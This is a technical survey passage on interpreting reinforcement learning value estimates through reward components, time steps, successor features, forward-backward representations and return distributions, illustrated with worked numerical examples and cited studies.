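*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of reward components on 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it attacked one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. They predicted each choice and then saw what the agent did. One group saw only this. A second group also saw bars for six reward components, a third saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect an estimate,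 and a fourth saw both. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

The group that saw both displays scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). With the groups pooled, people who saw reward bars scored higher than people who did not (p = 0.012), while the evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Prediction accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved with practice. At three of the decision points, the group with both displays did worst and the group with neither did best. People with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The study, which used a deliberately simple game, is fair evidence that reward bars help people describe an agent, but it gives little reason to think they help people predict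 its actions.

Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent's estimates included large penalties for damaging its allies, even for actions that attacked enemies. Yet the finished agent never seemed to attack an ally when it had another option. Anderson and colleagues traced this to training with Sarsa. During training the agent sometimes moved at random and hit allies, and the heads learned the value of the policy that included those random moves. Because the heads all evaluated the same policy, their sum was consistent, but that policy was the wrong one for explaining the finished agent. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that exploring less during training would not solve this, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects.

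### Splitting by time

A value is also a sum over time. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With a discount of 0.95, the value of going up is 3.26 and the value of going down is 3.52. The expected discounted rewards at each step are (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for going up and (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for going down. Both routes give a total reward of 4 before discounting, so the drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner.

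Their method, Temporal Reward Decomposition, gives the network N + 1 outputs for each action, one for each of the next N rewards and one for everything later. If q′ is the vector of outputs for the best action in the next state, the training target is

(r, γq′₀, γq′₁, …, γ(q′_N−1 + q′_N))

The update shifts the next state's vector one place to the right, multiplies it by the discount factor, puts the reward just received in the first place, and adds the last two entries together. In the chain that starts at state A, the vector is (1, 0, 0) in the last state, (0, 0.9, 0) one step earlier and (0, 0, 0.81) at the start. The best action is the one with the highest total, so all the outputs evaluate the same policy. Towers and colleagues found that training only the total does not produce the right vector, which makes sense because many different vectors have the same sum.

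They converted existing DQN agents for three Atari games by training new networks to imitate them. With N = 25, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals. Training ran about 10% slower than ordinary DQN. The vectors explain the new agent, which may differ from the original in places.

Atari agents usually train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. In a game with no negative rewards, the expected reward on a step, before discounting, is then the probability of scoring on that step. In one Space Invaders position, the agent's estimates of future reward peaked sharply 6 and 15 steps ahead, and later peaks spread over several steps as the timing became less certain. In the underwater shooting game Seaquest, the estimates for firing and waiting differed only in two spikes, the first in favour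 of firing and the second in favour of waiting. Waiting therefore only delayed the reward slightly, which could not be seen from the two nearly equal action values alone.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, get the same kind of numbers from values with a limited horizon. Q₁ counts only the next reward, Q₂ counts the next two, and so on. The target for horizon h is r + γQ_{h−1}(s′,a′), where a′ is an action drawn from the policy under study. Subtracting neighbouring horizons isolates a single step, so the expected reward h steps ahead is (Q_{h+1} − Q_h)/γʰ, with Q₀ = 0. Each estimate bootstraps only from the one for the next shorter horizon, and they prove that the method converges when the values are stored in a table. The method can learn from exploratory data, which it needs to evaluate actions that the policy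 would never take. It can also estimate the probability that an event other than a reward happens on a given step.

One test of the method used a simulated taxi that burns fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would most likely pick up its passenger on step 4 or 5 and drop them off around step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and pick up the passenger from step 18 on. Comparing the two predictions shows that the policy changes its plan between 10 and 9 units of fuel. The mean squared errors of the predictions, measured against exact probabilities, were all below 0.001, but the largest single error ranged from 0.12 to 0.78 depending on the event. An explanation can therefore be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about one action.

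A finite list of steps also leaves out later rewards. If no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, the discounted rewards after the first H steps can add up to as much as γᴴ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and H = 40, this is about 67 out of a possible 100. Temporal Reward Decomposition puts this remainder into its last output, so we can at least see how large it is.

*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) leaves the critic unchanged and uses a simulator to look ahead. From the current state, the method draws 100 actions from the policy, simulates one step for each distinct action, and repeats this from every new state to a depth of three. The resulting tree records how often the policy picked each action, the rewards, and the critic's value for each state. The software then compares the most likely path with the path that starts with the second most frequent action, and advises a human operator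 to trust the agent, watch it or intervene.

In their case study, a PPO agent controls a traffic light, and an accident blocks a lane beyond the reach of its sensors. Ten simulated seconds after the blockage began, the software advised the operator to intervene, although the agent strongly favoured its choice and the observed traffic looked normal. This is weak evidence because it is a single case, and the advice came so early that it may have had little to do with the accident. A user study has yet to be done. A simulator that did not include the accident could not have revealed its effects. The software also labels a change along a path small or large by comparing it with the critic's value for the current state. A shaping potential can shift that value without changing the best policy, so the same future could receive different labels.

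### Both splits on the five states

The two splits give different information about the five states that have a value of 0.81. The step columns show expected discounted rewards.

| State | Gains | Penalties | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (delayed reward) | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| B (certain reward now) | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| C (uncertain reward now) | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
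| D (reward, then penalty) | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0 |
| E (policy may err) | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |

Splitting by component identifies D, the only state with a penalty. Splitting by time separates A from B and also identifies D and E. Splitting by time alone would miss a penalty that arrives on the same step as a larger gain, which is a reason to use both splits at once. Ruggeri and colleagues derive the formula for the combined split, which has one entry for each component on each step.

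B and C stay identical under both splits because every entry is an average, and a certain 0.81 has the same average as an 81% chance of 1. If the possible rewards are known to be 0 and 1, dividing E's entry of 0.81 by the discount of 0.9 gives a 90% probability of reward. The entry does not show whether the remaining 10% comes from the agent's mistakes or from chance.

### What a split leaves out

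Someone has to specify the reward components before training. This is easy when the designer wrote the reward as a sum, but many tasks give only a single number, such as a win or a loss. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) instead learns the components, which are chosen so that pursuing the reward from one does not also collect the reward from another. Learned components have no labels, so in the Gopher example Lu and colleagues had to check by hand which one represented the gopher.

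The component values also describe only the policy that the critic evaluated. Doubling the weight of the fuel penalty gives the correct new value of the old policy, but it doesn't predict what the agent would do after retraining. MacGlashan and colleagues add that the link between components and behaviour is weaker for algorithms that improve the policy using measured returns, because the critic's estimates affect the updates less.

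Finally, splitting a value does not explain how the network computed each part. Lu and colleagues examined an ordinary decomposed agent trained on the named reward components in Gopher. A saliency map for the component that rewards filling holes highlighted the scoreboard at the edge of the screen, although the score results from filling holes and does not cause it.

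## Successor features and general value functions

Reward components and time steps divide up a value that already contains the reward. A different split leaves the reward out at first and records only where the policy goes. The row of expected discounted visits from the three-state chain, (1, 0.9, 0.81), is such a record, and it would be the same for any reward. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, showed that TD methods can learn these rows from experience. The table that contains them all is the successor representation,

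M(s,s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

where 1(sₜ = s′) is 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. For the chain, in which the agent passes through states 1, 2 and 3 in order, the full table at γ = 0.9 is:

| Start | Visits to 1 | Visits to 2 | Visits to 3 | Value if leaving state 3 pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| State 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

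A row is trained by ordinary TD learning, with visits in place of rewards. The target is one visit to the current state plus the discounted row of the next state. For state 1, this gives (1, 0, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1, 0.9) = (1, 0.9, 0.81).

As before, a state's value is its row times the rewards. If the designer now adds a penalty of 0.5 for leaving state 2, the table stays the same and the value of state 1 becomes 0.81 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. Each term in the sum comes from one state, with state 3 adding 0.81 and state 2 subtracting 0.45. Dayan's purpose was to improve generalization by giving two states similar representations if similar states follow them. Language models may also contain similar codes, which a later section discusses.

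Published numbers of this kind depend on the definition used. Some definitions count from the next state, which would make the first row (0, 1, 0.9). Others multiply everything by 1 − γ, which would give (0.1, 0.09, 0.081).

### From states to features

A table with one column per state is impossible for a video game or a robot. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the states with a short list of features. Let φ be a vector of d numbers describing one step, and suppose the expected reward for that step is a weighted sum of them, r = φ·w. The successor features ψ are the expected discounted sums of φ under a policy π, and because the weights don't change over time, they come out of the sum:

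Q^π(s,a) = ψ^π(s,a)·w

The successor features satisfy a Bellman equation with φ in the place of the reward,

ψ^π(s,a) = E[ φ + γψ^π(s′,a′) ]

where a′ is the action that π takes in the next state. A network can therefore learn ψ with the same methods as any critic. Finding w is easier, since it only requires a regression of observed rewards on observed features.

Suppose the chain is a delivery route. The first feature is fuel burned, which is 1 on every step, and the second is 1 only when the agent leaves state 3 and delivers its parcel. Computed backwards from state 3, ψ is (1, 1) in state 3, (1, 0) + 0.9 × (1, 1) = (1.9, 0.9) in state 2, and (2.71, 0.81) in state 1. With w = (0, 1), only the delivery is rewarded, and the value of state 1 is 0.81. If each unit of fuel now gives a reward of −0.1, w becomes (−0.1, 1) and the value is 0.81 − 0.271 = 0.539, with no further learning. If the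 features are the named reward components of a task, ψ is the vector of component values. Successor features can also track events that don't affect the current reward, such as fuel use under the first w.

*Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) describes the weights as the agent's preferences for the features. Barreto and colleagues compare them to the tastes of an animal that is sometimes hungry and sometimes thirsty, but add that a weight can also represent how available something is. A low weight on food could then mean that the animal is full or that there is little food around.

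### Reusing old policies for a new reward

As with reweighted reward components, the recomputed value is still the old policy's value. If fuel cost 0.5 per unit, the formula would give 0.81 − 1.355 = −0.545 for state 1. An agent that could cancel the trip without penalty should do so and get 0, but ψ describes a policy that always drives to the end.

Generalized policy improvement, also from Barreto and colleagues, partly solves this problem by keeping a library of policies. For a new w, the agent computes Qᵢ = ψᵢ·w for every policy πᵢ in the library and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. If none of the estimates is off by more than ε, the resulting policy π satisfies

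Q^π(s,a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s,a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

With exact values, the new policy is at least as good as every old one in every state, because the agent could always continue with the old policy it has just chosen and switches only when another offers at least as much value. If the values contain errors, the new policy may do worse than an old one, and the permitted loss grows with the horizon. An error of 0.01 permits a loss of up to 0.2 at γ = 0.9 and 2 at γ = 0.99.

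A second theorem concerns how close the result is to the best possible policy for the new task. If each old policy was optimal for its own weights wⱼ, the shortfall is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1, exact values and a nearest old task at a distance of 0.1, it allows a shortfall of 2. Still, it gives a meaning to distances between weight vectors, since an agent should do well on a task close to one it has already solved.

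In one test by Barreto and colleagues, an agent walked through four rooms collecting objects of three classes. The rewards for the classes changed every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in a row. The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of a method that reuses old policies without them, and that method earned about twice as much as plain Q-learning. Features that the agent learned during the first 20 tasks gave good results sooner than hand-made features that represented the rewards exactly. Barreto and colleagues suggest that this was because the learned features were active over most of the environment and so gave a denser training signal. This also makes the learned features harder to interpret, because a feature that is active almost everywhere is hard to name.

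The stored values can also underestimate the agent's return. Suppose a gold coin lies one step to the left and a silver coin two steps to the right, each worth 1, with γ = 0.9. One old policy fetches the gold and stays there, and the other fetches the silver and stays there. At the start, their values are 1 and 0.9, so the agent goes left. Once it has the gold, staying is worth 0 and fetching the silver is worth 0.81, so it turns around. Its actual return is 1 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 1.729, but the highest estimate at the start was 1, and the successor features behind that estimate included the gold but not the silver. An explanation based on those features would leave out the trip to the silver.

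### General value functions

Successor features add up chosen signals under the agent's policies, with a fixed discount. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, let the designer choose the policy and the stopping rule as well. The result is a general value function, which has three main ingredients:

- the cumulant, the signal to add up (they call it a pseudo-reward);
- the target policy, which the prediction assumes the agent will follow;
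- the continuation function γ(s), the probability that the sum carries on when the agent arrives in state s.

They also allow a final reward when the sum stops. An ordinary discount of 0.9 is the special case in which the sum has a 10% chance of stopping at every step. On this reading, the 0.81 in the chain is the probability that the sum is still running when the reward arrives.

With a cumulant of 1 and a continuation of 1 until the episode ends, the prediction is the expected number of remaining steps, which is 3, 2 and 1 in the chain. Sutton and colleagues learned predictions like this on a mobile robot:

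| Prediction | Target policy | Cumulant | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps until an obstacle | Always drive forward | 1 | 0 once the front infrared sensor passes a threshold, otherwise 1 |
| Steps until standstill | Always brake | 1 | 0 once a wheel's speed falls below a threshold, otherwise 1 |
| One successor feature, for comparison | One of the agent's policies | φᵢ | A constant, such as 0.9 |

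Sutton and colleagues regard such predictions as knowledge whose truth can be clearly tested. Each step on their robot lasted about 30 milliseconds, so a prediction of 40 steps to an obstacle is accurate if the robot would take about 1.2 seconds to reach it when driving forward. The predicted times to an obstacle closely matched the measured ones. The braking prediction was accurate on carpet, and it adjusted when the researchers held the robot in the air and then put it on a wooden floor.

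Predictions can also build on one another. Sutton and colleagues propose defining "near an obstacle" as the probability of a high bump-sensor reading within a few seconds of random movement. The robot could then use this definition to predict whether it will be near an obstacle after following a wall to its end. They left the question of how to choose actions using such knowledge mostly to future work.

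The Horde architecture runs many learners in parallel on the same stream of experience. While a robot spun at random for 100,000 steps, eight learners each found a policy that maximized a different sensor reading. Learning the policies one at a time would have taken about 25,000 steps each, or 200,000 in total. White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) had earlier reported in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* that a robot could learn thousands of predictions accurately in real time, but that work covered only one policy at a time.

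A set of general value functions is easier to interpret than a single reward critic because a person chose what each one predicts. But the labels depend on the sensors. "Obstacle" in the table means an infrared reading above a threshold, which may miss a wall that reflects infrared light poorly. The choice of target policy also determines what a prediction can explain. The predicted time to an obstacle when driving forward describes the world, whether or not the robot intends to drive forward. A prediction can describe an agent's plans only if the target policy is the agent's own, as in Ruggeri and colleagues' forecasts of when a simulated taxi would refuel or pick up its passenger. As with a critic, an accurate prediction is not evidence that the policy uses it.

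### Learning the factors without naming them

Hand-chosen features only help with rewards that someone anticipated. Reaching any chosen spot in a maze, for example, would take one feature per spot. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, instead learn both factors of the visit table from experience without rewards. Their forward-backward (FB) representation consists of two networks, F and B, which each output d numbers. A vector z, also of length d, selects a policy π_z. Training pushes the networks toward

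M^π_z(s,a,s′,a′) ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′)

where M counts discounted future visits to the pair (s′,a′) and ρ is that pair's share of the training data. F describes where the agent can go from a state, and B describes how a state can be reached.

When a reward function r arrives, the action values of π_z are M multiplied by r. F doesn't depend on the future pair, so it comes out of the sum, and what remains is a single vector:

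z_r = average of r(s′,a′) B(s′,a′) over the training data

The action values are then F(s,a,z)·z_r. Touati and Ollivier define π_z as the policy that takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z. If z = z_r, that policy always takes the best action according to its own action values, so it is optimal. The agent can therefore act on a new reward without planning or further training if the two networks are accurate.

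The chain has only one policy, so the calculation is short. If the training data contain each state equally often, one exact solution sets F for each state to its row of the visit table, and B to (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3) for states 1, 2 and 3. If leaving state 3 gives a reward of 1, z_r is one third of (0, 0, 3), or (0, 0, 1), and the value of state 1 is (1, 0.9, 0.81)·(0, 0, 1) = 0.81.

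In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier's agent learned to reach chosen positions on the screen about as well as an agent trained specifically for reaching goals. It could also do tasks the other agent had not trained for. To make it reach a goal while avoiding forbidden places, they set z to B(goal) minus a multiple of the sum of B over the forbidden places. The vector z can therefore be interpreted through the rewards that produce it.

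The individual entries of F, B and z have no fixed meaning, because multiplying all three by the same rotation matrix leaves the products F·B and F·z unchanged. In the chain, for example, we can rotate the axes so that the new first axis is the sum of the old first and third axes divided by √2, and the new third axis is the old third minus the old first, also divided by √2. The forward vector of state 1 then changes from (1, 0.9, 0.81) to (1.28, 0.9, −0.13), and z changes from (0, 0, 1) to (0.71, 0, 0.71). Their product is still 0.81, but the third entry of the forward vector, which used to count visits to state 3, is now −0.13. Touati and Ollivier prove that the same freedom exists for any invertible matrix, if F and B change in matching ways. Their training procedure standardizes B, which removes the freedom to stretch the axes but not the freedom to rotate them. Successor features have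 the same freedom if the training algorithm learns φ and w as well as ψ.

Rotations preserve distances and angles, so the layout of the vectors can still be informative. Touati and Ollivier give the example of k squares in a ring. However large k is, two numbers are enough to encode an optimal policy for reaching any square, if they place each square at an angle of 360°/k from the next. The angle between two vectors then shows how far apart their squares are, although neither number means anything alone. In a continuous maze, Touati and Ollivier found that the learned vectors separated places on opposite sides of a wall, even though the places were close together on the map.

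### Later work on learned features

More recent papers have tried to work out which features such methods ought to learn. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) calls the reasoning behind earlier choices somewhat heuristic. For deterministic environments, it proves that the best features, measured by expected performance over a family of tasks, are eigenfunctions of a particular matrix. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) uses eigenvectors of the transition matrix as features. If φᵢ is such a feature, its expected value on the next step is λφᵢ for some constant λ, and summing over time gives

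ψᵢ = φᵢ + γλφᵢ + γ²λ²φᵢ + … = φᵢ/(1 − γλ)

Each successor feature is the original feature times a constant, so no network has to learn it. At γ = 0.9, the constant is 6.9 for a feature that fades slowly (λ = 0.95) and 1.8 for one that fades quickly (λ = 0.5). This makes the value estimate easy to compute and its structure transparent, but the features are patterns spread over the whole environment, and there is no reason to expect them to match things people have words for.

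FB representations are also harder to learn than the original theory suggests. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact solution needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. With fewer dimensions, the error in the optimal action values is arbitrarily large for some rewards. Training is also circular because F and the policy depend on each other. In an environment with only three states and three actions, FB's visit estimates still had an error of 0.04 after 100,000 training steps.

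Zheng and colleagues also use a check that would help anyone inspecting such a network. Multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding a constant can't change which policy is best, so an exact F must output the same vectors for both versions of the reward. FB narrowly failed the check, with an error of 0.0001. Their simpler variant, one-step FB, removes the circularity by learning the future visits of only the fixed policy that collected the data. It passed the check with an error of 5 × 10⁻⁹ and was best or close to best in five of ten benchmark domains. It scored 645 against FB's 246 on tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, but 379 against FB's 400 on tasks with a two-legged walker.

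One-step FB is also easier to interpret, because F always refers to the same policy. But the agent doesn't follow that policy afterwards, so the values can be misleading in the same way as in the strategy game, where an agent's estimates included penalties for attacks it had made only while exploring.

Robotics researchers have started to use the vector z as an instruction. *P-BFM* (2026) trains a humanoid robot with FB so that z specifies the intended behaviour, while a separate network with perceptual input adapts the movement to the terrain. An observer can infer the intended behaviour from z, but very little about how the robot will place its feet.

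### What can go wrong when reading the parts

Successor features separate the reward from the policy and the environment, but they don't separate the policy from the environment, so a change in ψ can come from either. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), the environment's dynamics change over time, so both φ and ψ have to adapt, which can cause instability and interference between old and new learning. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) describes universal successor features, which take a code for the policy as an extra input so one network can cover many policies. The output for an unfamiliar code is a guess based on similar policies.

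Rewards that the features can't express are a subtler problem. In the delivery example, states 1 and 2 have the same features, (1, 0), so no choice of weights can give them different rewards. Suppose the delivery has a reward of 1, passing through state 2 has a reward of −0.5, and using fuel has no penalty. A regression over the three states splits the state 2 penalty evenly between states 1 and 2 and finds w = (−0.25, 1.25). The estimated value of state 1 is 0.335, close to the true 0.36, but the estimate for state 2 is 0.65 instead of 0.4. The weights also misleadingly assign a penalty of 0.25 to fuel and a reward of 1.25 to the delivery. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) calls this dependence on the features the central limitation of the approach.

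FB networks of limited size lose information about rewards in a similar way. Touati and Ollivier note that these networks treat any reward uncorrelated with B as zero, and that fine spatial detail tends to be lost first. In a small maze with d = 25, their agent often stopped right next to its goal. An agent may still behave acceptably when the features are incomplete. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some performance guarantees still hold for tasks outside the span of the features. These guarantees do not apply to explanations based on the weights.

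A network that learns φ and ψ together can also find a useless solution. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (2024) describes how φ can collapse to the same vector c in every state. In a task that never ends, ψ = c/(1 − γ) then satisfies the Bellman equation with zero loss, and every action has the same value. The paper prevents this collapse by training ψ through the action values it produces and taking φ from the same network's normalized hidden layer. But a loss on the action values only constrains the product ψ·w, so, as with the reward vectors of Towers and colleagues, the individual components can be wrong even when their total is correct.

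Missing data also cause errors. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that FB overestimates the value of actions absent from the training data, and that its estimates rise as the dataset gets smaller or poorer. In one maze, Jeen deleted every leftward move from the data. FB then failed to reach either of two goals, while a version trained to lower its estimates for missing actions reached both.

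If φ is known and a simulator is available, the Monte Carlo check for values also works for ψ, with features in place of rewards. It would reveal errors in the components of ψ even when the value computed from them is correct. It would not reveal a collapsed φ, because the predicted and sampled feature sums would still match, so it also makes sense to check that the features vary between states and predict the observed rewards.

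## Reading a predicted distribution of returns

State B gives a certain reward of 0.81, while state C gives an 81% chance of a reward of 1. Splitting their values by component and by time does not distinguish them. To tell them apart by their future rewards alone, a critic has to predict the probability of each possible return.

Let Z(s,a) be the return after the agent takes action a in state s, treated as a random quantity. Its mean is Q(s,a). The distributional Bellman equation is

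Z(s,a) =ᴰ R + γZ(S′,A′)

where =ᴰ means that both sides have the same probability distribution, and the capital letters show that the reward, the next state and the next action are random. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for a fixed policy, applying this equation repeatedly to any initial guess converges to the true distribution. If the policy changes during learning, the means still converge, but the distributions may not. Suppose one action always returns 0 and another returns +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the rule for breaking ties keeps switching between them, the predicted distribution for the previous state keeps switching too, although its mean stays at 0.

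For the five states with a value of 0.81, the true distributions are:

| State | Possible returns | Variance | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and D | Always 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| C | 1 (81%) or 0 (19%) | 0.154 | 1 |
| E | 0.9 (90%) or 0 (10%) | 0.073 | 0.9 |

The distribution separates C and E from the other states and from each other, but separating A, B and D from one another requires the splits by time and by component.

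### Two ways to learn a distribution

A network can't output an arbitrary distribution, so it needs a simplified form. The categorical method of Bellemare and colleagues, known as C51, gives the network 51 outputs per action. These are the probabilities of 51 fixed returns, called atoms, spaced evenly from −10 to 10. For each recorded step, training goes as follows:

1. An older copy of the network predicts a distribution for every action in the next state, and the algorithm picks the action with the highest mean.
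2. The algorithm multiplies that action's atoms by γ and adds the reward, which scales and shifts the distribution.
3. The new positions usually fall between the fixed atoms. The algorithm projects the distribution back by splitting each probability between the two nearest atoms, with more going to the nearer one. Anything beyond the ends of the range goes to the last atom.
4. The network adjusts its probabilities toward this target by minimizing the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

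Suppose the atoms are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. After the right action in state E, the agent is certain to receive a reward of 1 on the following step, so all the probability in the next state is on atom 1. Scaling moves that probability to 0.9, and projection puts 40% of it on 0.75 and 60% on 1. The mean is still 0.9, but the distribution is now spread over two atoms even though the return is certain.

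Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, did the reverse. Their network outputs N returns, each with a fixed probability of 1/N, and training moves the returns. Output θᵢ estimates a quantile, the return that the agent falls below with probability τᵢ = (2i − 1)/2N. The update is

θᵢ ← θᵢ + α(τᵢ − 1[r + γz′ < θᵢ])

where α is the step size, z′ is one of the next state's predicted returns, chosen at random, and the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. For τ = 0.125, a target above the estimate raises it by 0.125α and a target below lowers it by 0.875α. The estimate settles where one target in eight falls below it. This method needs no projection onto fixed atoms, and the designer doesn't have to guess the range of returns in advance.

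With only four outputs, the quantiles are at 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%. State C becomes (0, 1, 1, 1), with a mean of 0.75. State E becomes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because its 10% chance of getting nothing lies below the lowest quantile. A reader would conclude that E has no risk. The 200 outputs that Dabney and colleagues used for Atari games can represent both states exactly.

The Monte Carlo check also works for distributions. In a small windy gridworld with two rooms and random movement, Dabney and colleagues ran the policy 1,000 times from the start state and recorded the returns, whose distribution had several peaks. They then trained 32 quantile estimates for 10,000 episodes, and the distance between the predicted and measured distributions shrank during training.

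### What peaks and tails reveal

Two peaks mean that the agent faces distinct possible outcomes, and the mean may be a return that never occurs, as in state C, where the return is never 0.81. Bellemare and colleagues show a moment in the Atari game Space Invaders when three of the actions would make the agent fire its laser too early and eventually lose the game. The predicted distributions for those actions put substantial probability on a return of 0, while the safe actions had similar distributions to one another. The difference in means would show only that firing was worse, but the distributions also show that it was worse because a loss had become likely.

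A long lower tail indicates a small chance of a very bad outcome. A state with a 99% chance of a return of 0.9 and a 1% chance of −8.1 also has a value of 0.81, and its median is 0.9, the same as E's. But C51 and the quantile method choose the action with the highest mean, so the tail affects their choice only through the mean. A predicted tail is therefore evidence that the critic represents a risk, but not that the agent tries to avoid it.

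Peaks can also appear because the network lacks information. In Pong, the exact timing of a reward depends on internal registers that the screen does not show. Bellemare and colleagues found two peaks in the agent's predictions over five consecutive frames, one for the case where the reward was still to come and one for the case where it was not. Since the network's input does not include past rewards, the network could not remove the peak for a coming reward even after the reward had arrived.

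Studies that use learned return distributions to explain or audit an agent seem to be rare. The Space Invaders and Pong cases are illustrations chosen by the method's inventors, not tests of whether the distributions help people understand an agent. *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to an audit. During training, it compares the return distributions of clinically similar patients and penalizes differences, so that these patients have similar prospects. An auditor could make the same comparison without changing the training, but would first need to check that the predicted distributions are accurate.

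### What the distribution does not show

The spread of a return distribution describes randomness in the environment and the policy. Both original papers stress that it does not measure how uncertain the network is about its prediction. For an action the agent has never tried, the critic still outputs a distribution, which may be a narrow peak in the wrong place.

*Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead learns a distribution over values, which describes the agent's ignorance about its environment. Suppose a reward of 1 is certain in one possible environment and has a 62% chance in another, and the agent considers both equally likely. The value is either 1 or 0.62, with an average of 0.81. Mixing the returns from the two environments gives an 81% chance of 1, the same as in state C. With more experience, the agent would learn which environment it is in, but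 the return from C would stay just as random. *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers both kinds of uncertainty and shows how to draw statistical inferences about a return distribution estimated from limited data.

The distribution also doesn't show which events produced each peak. A return of 0.9 in state E comes from a reward of 1 one step later, but an immediate reward of 0.9 would produce the same peak. A state's distribution doesn't show whether low returns come from the agent's mistakes or from chance, but comparing the distributions for each action can help. In E, the right action always returns 0.9 and the wrong one always returns 0, so the spread must come from the policy's choice between them. In C, the spread remains whichever action the agent takes. This comparison only works for the current step, because each action's distribution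 still mixes later chance events with later choices. If the environment is known to be deterministic, as Moerland and Broekens (2018) assume in *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL*, all of the spread comes from the policy.

### Which statistics bootstrapping can learn

Ordinary TD learning works because the mean return of a state depends only on the reward, the discount and the mean returns of the next states. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, call a set of statistics Bellman closed if it has the same property in every environment. The mean and variance together are Bellman closed, but the median alone is not. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of reaching state C, where the return is 1 with probability 0.81 and 0 otherwise, and a 40% chance of reaching a dead end worth 0, with no discount.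 Its chance of a return of 1 is 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.486, so its median return is 0. If we replace C with a state that always returns 1, the chance rises to 0.6 and the median becomes 1. C and its replacement both have a median return of 1, so a learner that stores only medians can't tell the two cases apart.

Rowland and colleagues prove that a finite set of statistics, each the average of some function of the return, is closed only if it is equivalent to a set of moments (the averages of the return, its square, its cube and so on). *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) gives a broader class that includes exponential functions. It also shows that the maximum and minimum can be closed, and that adding statistics can never make quantiles closed. So in general, neither the categorical nor the quantile method can learn its statistics exactly, even with a table instead of a network.

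Projection errors can add structure that the true distribution doesn't have. With the five atoms from before, the state just before the reward in chain A has 40% on 0.75 and 60% on 1. Projecting once more gives A 12% on 0.5, 52% on 0.75 and 36% on 1. A's true return is always 0.81, so the mean is still exact, but the prediction looks like a gentle hump. Bellemare and colleagues found that many learned distributions in Atari games were close to a bell curve even though the emulator is deterministic, which they attributed to repeated discounting and discretization. The same process can blur two real peaks into one.

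The estimated mean can also be wrong. State D leads to a penalty of 0.1, which is outside the range of the five atoms, so the projection moves it to 0 and D's estimated value becomes 0.9. Quantiles can miss the tails, as they did for state E. Rowland and colleagues built a five-state task in which these two errors made the categorical and quantile methods choose the wrong action.

More outputs reduce the errors, but the guarantees are weak. For 51 atoms and γ = 0.99, Rowland and colleagues bound the average error at 0.99 for statistics that lie between 0 and 1, though they note that learned distributions are often accurate in practice. The problem is still open for new methods. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists current workarounds, such as learning samples of the return directly.

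### Optimistic and pessimistic dopamine neurons

Expectiles are another family of statistics, and they are also used in a theory of the brain. A quantile depends on how many outcomes lie on either side of it, whereas an expectile also depends on how far away they are. The 0.5 expectile is the mean. In state C, the 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 expectiles are 0.59, 0.81 and 0.93.

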